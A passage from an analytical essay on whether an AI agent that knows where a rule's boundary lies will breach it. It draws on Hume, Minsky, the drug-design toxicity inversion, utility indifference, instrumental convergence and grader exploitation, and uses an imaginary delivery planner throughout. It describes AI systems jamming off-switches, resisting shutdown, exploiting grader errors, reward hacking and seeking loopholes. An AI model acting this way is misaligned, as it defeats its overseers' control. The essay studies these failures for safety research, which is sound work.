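A list of 960 approved routes matches the boundary exactly. If the list has only 500, the company gives up about half of the allowed routes, and a planner looking for a breach still needs a dozen tries and wouldn't know which of them had succeeded. A planner that picks an unlisted route therefore may not commit a breach, and it can be nearly sure of doing so only when the list is almost complete.

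### Not thinking of the window

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Negative Expertise* (1994) that much of human competence may consist in knowing what not to do. He complained that the expert systems of the time stored nearly all their knowledge as positive rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". In one of his examples, a person leaving a room doesn't even think of jumping out of the window. A program could imitate her by generating every exit and rejecting the bad ones. Minsky thought it would be more efficient to build the part that generates ideas in advance, perhaps from bad examples it had already learned, so that the bad options never come up.

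Although this looks like obedience through a smaller safe set, the person in the room still knows about the window even when she doesn't consider it. If asked, she would say at once that jumping would probably break her legs, and if the room caught fire, she would soon think of the window. Minsky allows that the mechanism keeping such options out of mind can be reversed, remarking that a creative artist who wants unconventional ideas may have to un-suppress some of the usual censors. An agent of this kind is safer from idle temptation than one that inspects every forbidden option and rejects it, but it still has the means to produce a breach and should not get credit for lacking them.

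Elsewhere in the essay, Minsky comes closer to describing real ignorance of the boundary. He says people look for "islands of consistency", where common-sense reasoning seems safe, and also work to find and mark the unsafe edges of those islands. He considered these complementary kinds of knowledge and thought researchers had neglected the second. But someone content to stay well within the safe region could manage with the first alone. An observer would struggle to tell her from someone who knows exactly where the edges are and avoids them because, as Minsky points out, knowledge of what not to do never appears in behaviour.

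He also sketches a mind in which the recogniser could do very little damage by itself. One part, A, is connected to the outside world, and the other, B, is connected only to A. B can notice that A is repeating itself or making things worse, and can make it stop and try something else, even if B has no concept of what A's activities mean in the outside world. B's knowledge of bad patterns would not enable B to act in that world, but it might enable the mind as a whole to do so, because B can influence A.

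### Knowing that, knowing how, and being able

An agent can recognise a breach without being able to commit it. A child knows that emptying a bank vault is forbidden but doesn't know how to open the vault. A retired safe-breaker might know how and still be unable to do it, because his hands shake or a guard is standing at the door. Premise 3 requires both the know-how and the ability.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it isn't. If acting intelligently always required first considering some fact or rule, nobody could ever begin, because considering can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, and doing it intelligently would require an earlier act of considering. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual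 knowledge. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that some particular way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this practically, not merely as a description. They also separate know-how from ability, arguing that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

The child's verdict about the vault does not amount to know-how on either view. For Ryle, no number of verdicts adds up to a skill. For Stanley and Williamson, the child does not know of any particular method that it is a way for her to open the vault, and knowing that opening it is forbidden does not fill that gap. Their disagreement matters more when the aim is to keep the know-how from an agent. If know-how consists of facts, it makes sense to ask which facts to withhold, though the agent would also have to grasp them in the practical way. If it is a skill that comes with practice,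 it would be wiser to watch what the agent practises.

Ryle gives the dual-use argument some support. He held that a competent critic of prose or embroidery must at least know how to write or sew, even if not as well as the person being criticised. If that is right, an auditor who can detect subtle frauds must have some skill at fraud. This is plausible for breaches that are themselves skilled performances, but much less so for others, since someone can see that a vault is empty without any skill at burglary.

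How much a verdict of "breach" helps an agent commit one also depends on how the predictor describes actions. "Empty the vault" specifies only a result, so the agent still has to work out how to bring it about, just as a beginner at chess can recognise checkmate without being able to force it on a grandmaster. "Turn the dial to 14, then 52, then 7" describes movements that almost anyone can make. When the predictor labels actions the agent can already perform, the agent has nothing left to work out once one of them is labelled a breach. The routes on the planner's list are actions of this kind.

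### The drug-design experiment

The best-known real test of the step from recognising a breach to producing one comes from a company that was trying to avoid poisons. In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm, to speak about how somebody might misuse drug-design software, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sean Ekins, the firm's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a scientist there, decided to find out. They published the result with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins reproduces much of their account in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

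The firm's software generates new molecules and scores them. Normally the score rises with a molecule's predicted activity against a disease target and falls with its predicted toxicity. The team changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also raised the score, a kind of change programmers sometimes make by accident. In less than six hours the system had generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included several known chemical warfare agents, although these were not in the training data, and many new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

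The predictor could not have done this by itself. A toxicity model only scores the molecules it is given, and there are far too many possible drug-sized molecules to search at random (a common estimate is 10^60). The system also had a generator, trained on a large collection of drug-like molecules to propose plausible ones. A second model predicted biological activity, and a graded score guided the generator. In Scientific American, one outside expert compared such a network to something that tells researchers which roads lead to the biological activity they want. People chose the target and the threshold, decided to start the search, and steered it towards compounds resembling a known nerve agent. That steering makes the reappearance of known agents less surprising, but their reappearance is still some evidence that the list was not all false positives.

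The firm already owned almost all of these parts because it needed them to design medicines. Urbina told the magazine that the work was no different from things the company had done before. The description-length argument is most convincing in cases like this, because an agent that generates options, scores them and keeps the best can already search, and needs only a different scoring criterion. Erasing the 40,000 molecules would achieve little, since the same system could generate them again within a day. A laboratory that only tested other people's molecules for toxicity would have had only the predictor.

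The list left out nearly everything needed to turn a prediction into a weapon. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or examine whether anyone could make them. High predicted scores also do not prove high toxicity. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a survey of AI in drug design, notes that models of molecular properties often generalise poorly because their data are sparse or biased. The novel molecules on the list were of a kind that no data covered. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI methods for cancer drugs, sensibly interprets the experiment as showing how easily someone could redirect the system and how productive the search then was, but not that the listed molecules are in fact toxic.

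Critics have pointed to the same gap. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) says the inversion was obvious to anyone in the field and calls the paper an example of "trivial genius". He accepts that a system for avoiding toxicity can also seek it, but rejects the inference that this poses a real threat. He argues that no model can reliably judge whether a compound is feasible to make, and that plenty of drugs that ought to work fail when tried. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, similarly told Scientific American that past programmes have repeatedly found theoretical possibilities impossible in practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, replied that a fast supply of candidates could still speed the process up. These positions are compatible, because a list of candidates can shorten one stage of a project, the only stage the experiment measured, without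 making the others any easier.

The team's own proposals mostly restrict the parts around the predictor, not the predictor itself. They suggested vetting users and offering the software through an interface that could require low predicted toxicity and cap the number of molecules a user may generate at once. The cap makes searching more laborious, and the toxicity requirement keeps users from reversing the score to look for toxic molecules. Either measure might stop a casual user. Von Csefalvay doubts that they would stop a determined group, which could assemble its own tools, and fears that they would hinder legitimate research.

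*A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) returned to the case in the same journal four months later. In slides for later talks, Ekins reports that the editor and reviewers removed details even after the team had censored itself, and he asks whether anyone should have done the work at all. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cites the experiment to support the claim that models built to screen medicines for toxicity can in principle be repurposed to identify harmful chemicals. The advisers also recommend that the OPCW explore AI tools for mapping chemicals that resemble known warfare agents so that it can prepare for new threats, which would mean inspectors searching for forbidden things in order to enforce the ban on them.

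## The reply that knowledge is harmless without motive

If chemical-weapons inspectors and a poisoner used the same AI tool to find chemicals that resemble known nerve agents, they would get the same list. The inspectors would use it to extend the ban, and the poisoner would try to make something on it. The usual reply to the dual-use argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Beliefs alone do not move an agent to act.
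2. A deliberate breach is an action, so something besides belief must count in its favour.
3. In this agent, nothing does.

So the agent will not deliberately cross the boundary, however much it knows about it. The first two premises are philosophical claims about agents in general, but Premise 3 is about a particular agent, and whoever builds or trains that agent has to make it true.

### Hume on reason and desire

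The usual source for premise 1 is the philosopher David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume says that reasoning works out abstract relations, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Hume adds that we don't care whether one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. In his view, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it.

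The delivery planner's 40 rows marked "breach" are knowledge of this kind, because they link certain routes to a working day of more than nine hours. A planner that has no preference about anything those routes lead to will not use those rows.

Premise 3 has to cover everything the agent wants, not just its attitude to rules, because ordinary goals can supply a motive to breach. Hume says that a desire for one thing spreads to its causes and effects as we discover them by reasoning. A hungry man who learns that the key to the larder is under the doormat will want to lift the mat, which he had no desire to do before. Knowledge can't create his hunger, but it can direct it towards a new object, and that object may be forbidden.

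People who give this reply less often quote Hume's second conclusion, that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either: "Nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse". On this view, knowing that an action is forbidden cannot by itself restrain anyone. When knowledge seems to hold someone back, Hume thinks the real cause is a calm desire, such as benevolence, which produces so little emotion that people mistake it for reason.

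### The genie that knows and doesn't care

Premise 1 therefore cuts both ways. If knowing how to do wrong does not make an agent do wrong, knowing what is right does not make it do right. Writers on AI alignment have a slogan for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites in a 2025 series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

A machine could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and still have goals that make no reference to them. The slogan is a reply to optimists who overlook this possibility. They think that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. They reason that if the makers ask it to fulfil their wishes and the result is a disaster, the machine must be stupid, weak or spiteful.

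The designers have to specify the machine's goals before it is clever enough to help, so they must rely on their own incomplete understanding, even if they simply tell it to do what they mean. Later the machine may understand exactly what they should have written, but it will have no reason to rewrite its goals unless doing so would serve the goals it already has. An instruction to become good once it understands goodness would need a test of what counts as good, and the designers would have to get that test right at the start.

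This argument is strongest for a machine whose goals someone writes by hand. Developers first train today's language models on a vast amount of human writing, and only then try to shape the models' conduct. Carlsmith accepts that such a system could know what "honesty" means without caring about it, but argues that learning the concept early makes training more likely to build the system's motives around it. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people want to maximise their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept.

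If he is right, an agent needs to know where the boundary is in order to care about it. That gives designers a reason to teach it, which is missing from the argument that such knowledge is dangerous.

### Can moral knowledge motivate by itself?

Some philosophers reject premise 1, at least for moral beliefs. J. L. Mackie attributed the most extreme version to Plato, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). On this view, anyone who grasps the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever her other inclinations, so a city can trust its philosopher-kings with unchecked power. If this were true, teaching an agent moral rules would guarantee that it kept them, so the danger conclusion would be false for those rules.

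Contemporary philosophers reject the claim that people who know what is right always do it. Those who disagree with Hume, among them Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, hold that a moral belief can produce some motivation without an existing desire. Depression, weakness of will or other desires may still overcome that motivation.

Hume's defenders point out that two people can both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, but only one of them donates. His critics answer that the other person may have a competing motive or differ in some further belief. A more sophisticated argument for Hume's view is that a belief ought to change when it fails to fit the facts, whereas a desire can persist and lead the agent to change the facts, so no single state could be both. Margaret Little replies that a single state could be both if it had two objects, for example if it were a belief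 that something ought to happen and a desire that it happen.

The critics also appeal to experience. A man who resists temptation will usually explain that he believed resisting was right, without mentioning a desire. But people often misjudge their own motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such arguments may never settle the matter, because each side's plausibility depends on larger theories of agency. Michael Smith calls a closely related puzzle "the moral problem" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012). The puzzle is how moral judgments can be beliefs and also motivate people, if beliefs need a desire before they motivate anyone.

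Even if Hume's critics are right that moral judgments can motivate by themselves, this wouldn't apply to "this route breaks the nine-hour rule", which is a factual judgment. Both sides agree that plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, don't move anyone by themselves. A violation predictor could therefore keep producing such verdicts without ever moving the agent to act.

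Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong and remain wholly unmoved. They usually say that the amoralist, who seems to do just that, is insincere or doesn't grasp the concept of wrongness. They could say the same about an AI system that classified every moral case correctly and was indifferent to the answers, but denying that it makes moral judgments would not change what it does.

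The critics' view could also undermine the reply. If a moral belief can motivate by itself, removing an agent's desire to break a rule would not be enough, because the agent might come to believe the rule is unjust. An agent that came to believe the nine-hour limit was keeping insulin from patients would have a motive to send out a ten-hour route, even if nobody had given it a desire to help patients.

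### Compensating an agent for being switched off

A designer might want something firmer than a theory of motivation, such as a proof that an agent can understand a safeguard and still gain nothing by defeating it. Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being shut down with exactly what it would lose. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, analyses this method.

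Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 0, and its operator will press the off-switch with probability p. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p). If it jams the switch, which lowers its payoff by 1, it gets 9 for certain. So it will jam the switch whenever it thinks the chance of a press is above 10%.

Now the designer adds a correction of 10 that the agent receives if it is shut down. Leaving the switch alone is worth 10(1 − p) + 10p, which is 10 for any p, and jamming it is still worth 9. The agent may know who will press the switch, when they will press it, and which wire to cut, but it has no reason to use this knowledge.

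The correction has to be exactly right. If the value of continuing rises to 12 and the correction stays at 10, the agent loses 2 from a press and would again give up as much as 2p to prevent one. If the value of continuing falls to 7, the agent gains 3 from a press, so it has a motive to provoke the operator or press the switch itself. The general method avoids this by recalculating the correction for each action, using the agent's own estimates of what continuing and shutdown would be worth after that action.

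The correction makes shutdown worth as much as continuing, whatever the agent does, so the agent makes every choice as if nobody would ever press the switch, even though it knows about the switch. Suppose someone offers it a bet in which it gains 0.01 if the switch stays untouched and loses 5 if the operator presses it. With the bet, continuing is worth 10.01 and shutdown is worth −5, so the correction adds 15.01 to shutdown to bring it up to 10.01. The agent therefore takes the bet even if it is 99% sure that the operator will press the switch.

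The best-known defect is that the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. If the wire frays and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility from 10 to 9, the agent lets the switch fail. It will also leave the switch out of any helper it builds, if that saves effort. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would preserve its shutdown behaviour and pass it on, which indifference doesn't provide.

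### Tracing a path to the payoff

Another method is to diagram how an agent's choices affect its utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility and others for variables in the world, with arrows showing what influences what. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

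In one of their examples, a program chooses which posts to show a user, aiming to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks. The program may therefore benefit from polarising her, although its designers only wanted it to match her interests.

We can isolate this effect by supposing that the program shows its usual posts, but the user has the opinions that other posts would have given her. If she would click on 10% of the usual posts with her ordinary opinions and 13% with the altered ones, the extra three points come entirely from the change in opinion. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of the work, gives a rough test based on this comparison. If it shows a difference for some decision, the agent can benefit from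 controlling the variable, or would lose something by losing control of it.

A designer could remove the path by rewarding the program for the clicks it would get from a user who kept her original opinions. The posts would still change her mind, and the program might be able to predict how, but the change wouldn't increase its reward. The framework also distinguishes an incentive to control something from an incentive to respond to it. A route planner needs traffic information to choose a good route, but it can't benefit from controlling traffic that its choice of route doesn't affect.

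A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In the off-switch case, a path runs from the agent's decision through the switch to the agent's utility, but the correction cancels the incentive. The absence of a path rules out the incentive, provided the diagram is complete. If the program estimated the user's original opinions from a survey it could influence, a diagram with no arrow for that influence would make the test falsely reassuring.

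The test also misses rule breaches that an agent commits deliberately but wants nothing from. Suppose the planner's utility is the number of parcels it delivers. Its choice of route also affects the driver's hours, but the hours don't affect utility, so the planner has no control incentive over them. It will still send out a ten-hour route if that route carries the most parcels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an outcome as intended only if it helps the agent achieve utility. The long day doesn't, so it is a side effect. The breach is still deliberate, because the planner chose the route knowing that it was forbidden.

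### Weighing a breach and ruling it out

A city treasurer might consider stealing some of the city's money, weigh the gain against the risk and disgrace, and decide not to. Another might never treat theft as an option, although she knows how to do it. Both are honest today, but the first would steal if the sum were large enough.

McDowell's "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) describes people like the second treasurer. In his view, a virtuous person's understanding of her situation silences the reasons for acting badly rather than outweighing them, so they don't count as reasons for her at all. One version of the planner might subtract 20 parcels from the score of any overlong route, so it would still choose one that delivered 25 extra parcels. Another might give no credit for parcels on an overlong route, so it wouldn't choose one however many parcels it delivered.

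One objection to McDowell is that virtue often involves real loss. A woman who misses her sister's wedding to keep a promise has lost something, and it seems strange to say that the wedding gave her no reason to break the promise. A defender can answer that she may regret missing the wedding even though it was never a reason to break the promise.

In "Moral Incapacity" (1993), Bernard Williams writes about people who say "I can't" after thinking about what to do. He distinguishes this incapacity from being too weak or having a phobia because it expresses what the person cares about. A man who is incapable of betraying his friend might still give away a secret by accident, but he could not knowingly betray the friend. This kind of incapacity supports the reply because it prevents deliberate breaches without removing the knowledge of how to commit them, though accidental breaches remain possible.

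Harry Frankfurt's "volitional necessity" is similar, but it need not follow the person's judgment. In one of his examples, a mother decides it would be best to give her child up for adoption, then finds that she cannot go through with it. Her own will stops her, and she does not want the constraint removed. A constraint like this would be useful if an AI system had reasoned its way to a terrible plan, but it would also block the plan if the reasoning were correct.

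These accounts describe a kind of character without explaining how to produce it in a machine. They also don't help a city tell its two treasurers apart while the sums are small.

### Wanting the verdict and wanting the thing

A designer could try to make a violation predictor part of the agent's motive, so that the agent wants plans the predictor approves. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue against designs like this, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor cares only about a high score. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates.

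They illustrate this with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. He would act the same way at first in either case. But if he cares about her judgment, he then notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find that some string of scribbles on a blackboard made his model of his mother return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A son who cared about working hard and behaving well would have no reason to write the scribbles.

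The problem grows with the number of plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring plan out of ten will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the best-scoring out of a million by nearly 5. Real graders may make much larger errors on strange plans that nobody anticipated.

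The same violation predictor can therefore be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another, even if neither agent's goal is to break the rule. A planner whose goal is to keep drivers rested will use the predictor for information. But if the planner's goal is to get an "allowed" result from the predictor, it has a motive to find ten-hour routes that the predictor mistakes for eight-hour ones. Learning more about the predictor's errors then lets it get more breaches approved.

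In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner imagines a morning when the hard-working boy's friends are talking about a video game. The boy predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in class, so he asks one of them about a maths problem and walks away. The story is speculative, but it shows how knowledge of a possible breach can help an agent that wants to avoid one.

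Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence. He accepts an exception for a grader that approves only a few exact plans, because it leaves nothing to exploit. The planner's list of 100 approved routes is one such grader. He also concedes that someone else could deceive the hard-working boy by controlling what the boy sees. He claims only that the boy would not look for ways to deceive himself. That seems right, but it depends on the mother being able to make him care about work itself and not about her opinion of it.

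### Motives to reject a breach

Carlsmith doubts that designers can always satisfy premise 3. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and almost any such goal gives a system some reason to seek power. For these systems, he relies on motives that count against what he calls rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or trying to take over. Whether a system goes rogue depends on how much it wants the power, how averse it is to the means of getting it, how much it fears failure, and how content it is with the best permitted option. The reply still holds in a weaker form, in which the agent may have a motive to breach the rules as long as stronger motives oppose it.

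The motives he has in mind concern actions, not outcomes. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether the action in front of it involves lying, and refuses if it does. It does not try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. It would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimise breaches of its rules could conclude that it should commit one today, such as disabling a monitor, to prevent several tomorrow.

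For the same reason, Carlsmith thinks such motives need not be perfect. An AI system can recognise a cat in an unusual photograph with a flawed concept of a cat, but producing the most cat-like image possible might expose every flaw in the concept. Rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising the cat. A system might have a concept he calls "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in some strange cases, and still refuse to lie in every case that matters. This is a good answer to people who think an AI system's motives must be exactly right, though it depends on the system never meeting the strange cases.

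He names two main difficulties. The first is that an agent may keep to the rule and find another, equally harmful way to its goal. If the rule counts hours per shift, a planner that can't schedule a ten-hour shift might schedule two five-hour shifts a minute apart, and knowing exactly where the boundary lies helps it do this. The second is how much weight to give the rule. A large enough gain will outweigh the rule if the weight is too small, and the agent becomes too cautious to be useful if it is too large. An accident on the road could make any route take more than nine hours, so a planner that refused to risk any breach could not send out a single driver.

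Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that a rule should have finite weight. He also says that such rules work more like filters than like quantities to maximise. These ideas are hard to combine, because a filter removes an option whatever it offers, while a finite weight allows any breach if the benefit is large enough. The second treasurer, for whom theft is not an option, has a filter. Carlsmith's recommendation is closer to a version of the first treasurer who would steal only for a very large gain.

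### Producing, checking and keeping the motives

The reply assumes that designers can produce an agent without an effective motive to break the rules, check that they have succeeded, and keep the agent that way. Hume's argument supports none of these assumptions.

Producing the right motives is difficult partly because trainers can reward only the behaviour they can judge. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) warns that if trainers unknowingly reward a system for lying or cheating, they may teach it motives that lead to worse conduct elsewhere. Carlsmith adds that nobody knows which flaws in training lead to which kinds of misconduct; a system that cheats on its tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world.

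Checking an AI system's motives is hard because the most important test, giving it a real chance to take control, is too dangerous to run. If the system took the chance, the harm might be impossible to undo. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He doesn't think it is hopeless, and points out that he is confident his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. But he knows his friend as a fellow human being, and an AI system may be much less like him than his friend is.

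Whether an agent keeps its motives may depend on how its designers produced them. An agent that is merely indifferent to its off-switch has no reason to stay indifferent. If later training gave it a reason to jam the switch, it would have no contrary impulse, in Hume's sense, to resist the change. Turner and Baker's hard-working boy is better protected, because he expects that he would work less if his values changed, and so he tries to prevent that. But if his mother had made a mistake about what he should value, he would have the same reason to stop her from correcting it, and Carlsmith counts resistance to that sort of correction as rogue behaviour.

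## How ordinary goals supply a motive to breach

The reply that knowledge is harmless without motive applies only to an agent that has no reason to break a rule. An agent can have such a reason without any ill will. If a rule stops it from doing as well at its goal as it otherwise could, it has a reason to break the rule. It will act on that reason unless something in its design outweighs the reason or keeps the agent from considering it.

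### What one more hour is worth

The delivery company can measure the motive to breach the nine-hour rule in parcels. Suppose a driver who works h hours delivers 24h − h² parcels, with fewer in each hour than in the one before. The total peaks at 144 parcels on a 12-hour day, but the rule limits the planner to 135. A tenth hour would add 5 parcels, an eleventh 3 and a twelfth 1.

Economists call the value of loosening a restriction slightly its shadow price. Here it is the rate at which the total is still growing when the driver reaches the limit. That rate is 24 − 2h, or 6 parcels an hour at nine hours. (The tenth hour as a whole adds only 5 because the rate falls from 6 to 4 while the driver works it.)

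Now suppose the planner has the same knowledge and the same rule, but the round is smaller, so a driver delivers 16h − h² parcels in h hours. Deliveries peak at 64 parcels in an 8-hour day, and a ninth hour would reduce the total to 63. The limit does not bind, so its shadow price is zero. The planner may have a complete table of routes that exceed the limit and still have no reason to use any of them.

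The shadow price is also the smallest penalty that will keep the planner to nine hours. If the planner loses c parcels from its score for every hour past nine, its best day is 12 − c/2 hours as long as c is below 6. A penalty of 2 gives an eleven-hour day, and a penalty of 4 gives a ten-hour day. With a penalty of 6 or more, the best day is nine hours.

A penalty that works in June may fail in December, even if nobody changes the planner's goal, its table or the rule. If Christmas orders raise deliveries to 30h − h², the shadow price at nine hours doubles to 12, and a planner with a penalty of 6 an hour sends the driver out for twelve hours. A flat penalty of 20 parcels for any overlong route also fails. It is more than enough in June, when a planner can gain at most 9 parcels by ignoring the limit, but in December the best day is 15 hours, which delivers 36 more parcels than a nine-hour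 day.

A rule that reduces deliveries also gives the planner a reason to get it changed. In June, the planner could deliver 9 more parcels a day without the limit. If it could write to its manager, it might ask for a longer day, as an honest employee would. It would have the same reason to remove the limit itself if it could edit its own settings.

### Reasons that almost any goal supplies

The nine-hour rule hinders only agents that benefit from long days, but other rules hinder nearly every agent in some way. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the thesis of instrumental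 convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will switch a machine off before it finishes its job. A rule against touching the switch then lowers the machine's chance of success by two percentage points, which is the rule's shadow price. This is true whether the job is to win at chess, deliver parcels or fetch coffee. Rules about money, computing power and network access are similar. Unfortunately, these are also rules that people would especially want a capable machine to keep.

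Arbital sums up the problem in the phrase "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and shows how the same reasoning returns after each repair. Designers who make the machine want a shutdown button to exist may find that it wants nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to stop people from wanting it. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may build a helper to fetch the coffee anyway. (Utility indifference, described in the previous section, is an attempt to bring the price of the button to exactly zero.)

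Yudkowsky argues more broadly on the same page that searches we want contain searches we do not want. A program that looks for any way to get the coffee will, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to avoid being shut down, even if nobody wrote it to do so, because a shutdown could stop it from getting the coffee. His principle that we should never run a search for ways to hurt us is therefore hard to follow, since a useful search may include a harmful one.

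The thesis is about what would help an agent, and it doesn't predict that any particular system will act that way. The delivery planner ranks routes and can't represent its own off-switch, so its scores don't account for the two percentage points. A broader agent might take the switch into account but find that tampering with it would do its goal more harm than good. The argument is strongest for a system that considers many kinds of action and can work out their distant effects.

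### The nearest unblocked strategy

A rule that blocks an agent's best plan leaves the second-best plan open, and the two may be very similar. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what happens when designers penalise each bad behaviour as they discover it. Its example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it begins planning to give people heroin. They penalise that, so it plans to give people cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After they ban it from administering any such drug, it thinks of building a separate system to do so, and later of paying people to do it.

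Each plan changes just enough to avoid the newest penalty. The planner that replaced a ten-hour shift with two five-hour shifts a minute apart did the same thing on a small scale.

According to Arbital, this pattern requires certain conditions. The system must choose plans by a criterion, such as their consequences, that neighbouring plans would also meet. The domain must be too complicated for the designers to check every neighbour. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre has no loophole, because the designers can inspect all nine squares. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess programmers avoid this problem because the rules define a win. People sometimes meet these conditions too. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses that care only about the letter of the law often adopt a similar practice that barely escapes the ban.

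An agent of this kind can be dangerous without committing a breach. The capacity conclusion concerns deliberate breaches, so it does not cover this danger. A company that checks only whether its planner obeys the nine-hour rule will miss it too.

A commenter on the page, addressed as Paul, argues that the problem counts against one approach to building AI rather than against AI in general. He thinks a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a few improvised penalties is so obviously doomed that reasonable people will not build it. The page's author answers that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, even if their designers start with a different plan. Paul is surely right about the happiness machine, but improvised penalties are common in ordinary software. The planner whose score drops by 20 parcels for an overlong route is the kind of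 system he describes.

As a remedy, Arbital suggests letting the system act only within categories that people have actively approved, instead of letting it do anything they have not yet banned. The planner's list of 100 approved routes works this way.

### How selection finds the predictor's mistakes

Suppose the company replaces penalties with a strict filter. The planner discards every route that its violation predictor labels "breach", however many parcels the route would deliver, and picks the best of the rest, so it never chooses a breach that the predictor has flagged.

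The predictor labels all 960 allowed routes correctly and catches 38 of the 40 overlong ones, so 962 routes pass the filter and 2 of those are breaches. If the planner picked at random among the 962, it would send out an overlong route about one morning in 481. But if longer routes deliver more parcels, the best-scoring route is one of the 2 breaches, and the planner will choose it every morning as long as the routes and scores stay the same.

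The breach is accidental, but it results from how the planner chooses routes. The planner favours routes that deliver more parcels, and these tend to be long. The filter removes the long routes it detects, which leaves the ones it misses at the top of the ranking. If the predictor missed only one long route instead of two, the risk would halve for a planner that chose at random, but it might not change for this one.

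The link between length and score needn't be perfect. Suppose the company draws up fresh routes each morning, the scores of allowed routes follow a bell curve, and long routes score two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. One of the two missed routes would then score highest on more than one morning in five, roughly a hundred times as often as a random choice would pick one. If long routes scored no better than the others, picking the highest-scoring route would add nothing to the risk.

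Turner and Baker warned about an agent that looks for a grader's errors because its goal is a high grade. The planner here is only trying to get parcels, but that is enough to lead it to the predictor's errors if those errors lie where the parcels are.

### Systems that recognised a rule and broke it

The planner is imaginary, but AI developers have often seen real systems break rules in pursuit of an ordinary goal. Many of these cases involve reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For the dual-use argument, it matters when the system knew it was doing this. A model that admits to cheating only when asked afterwards may not have realized it until then. If the conflict with the task's purpose appears in its reasoning before it acts, the breach is deliberate.

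METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looked for reward hacking in its own evaluations by monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the cheating it found to misalignment, on the grounds that the systems were aware that it went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. METR found cases through the models' written reasoning, which suggests that they were aware of this during the task, but its brief statement doesn't distinguish such awareness from what models admitted later.

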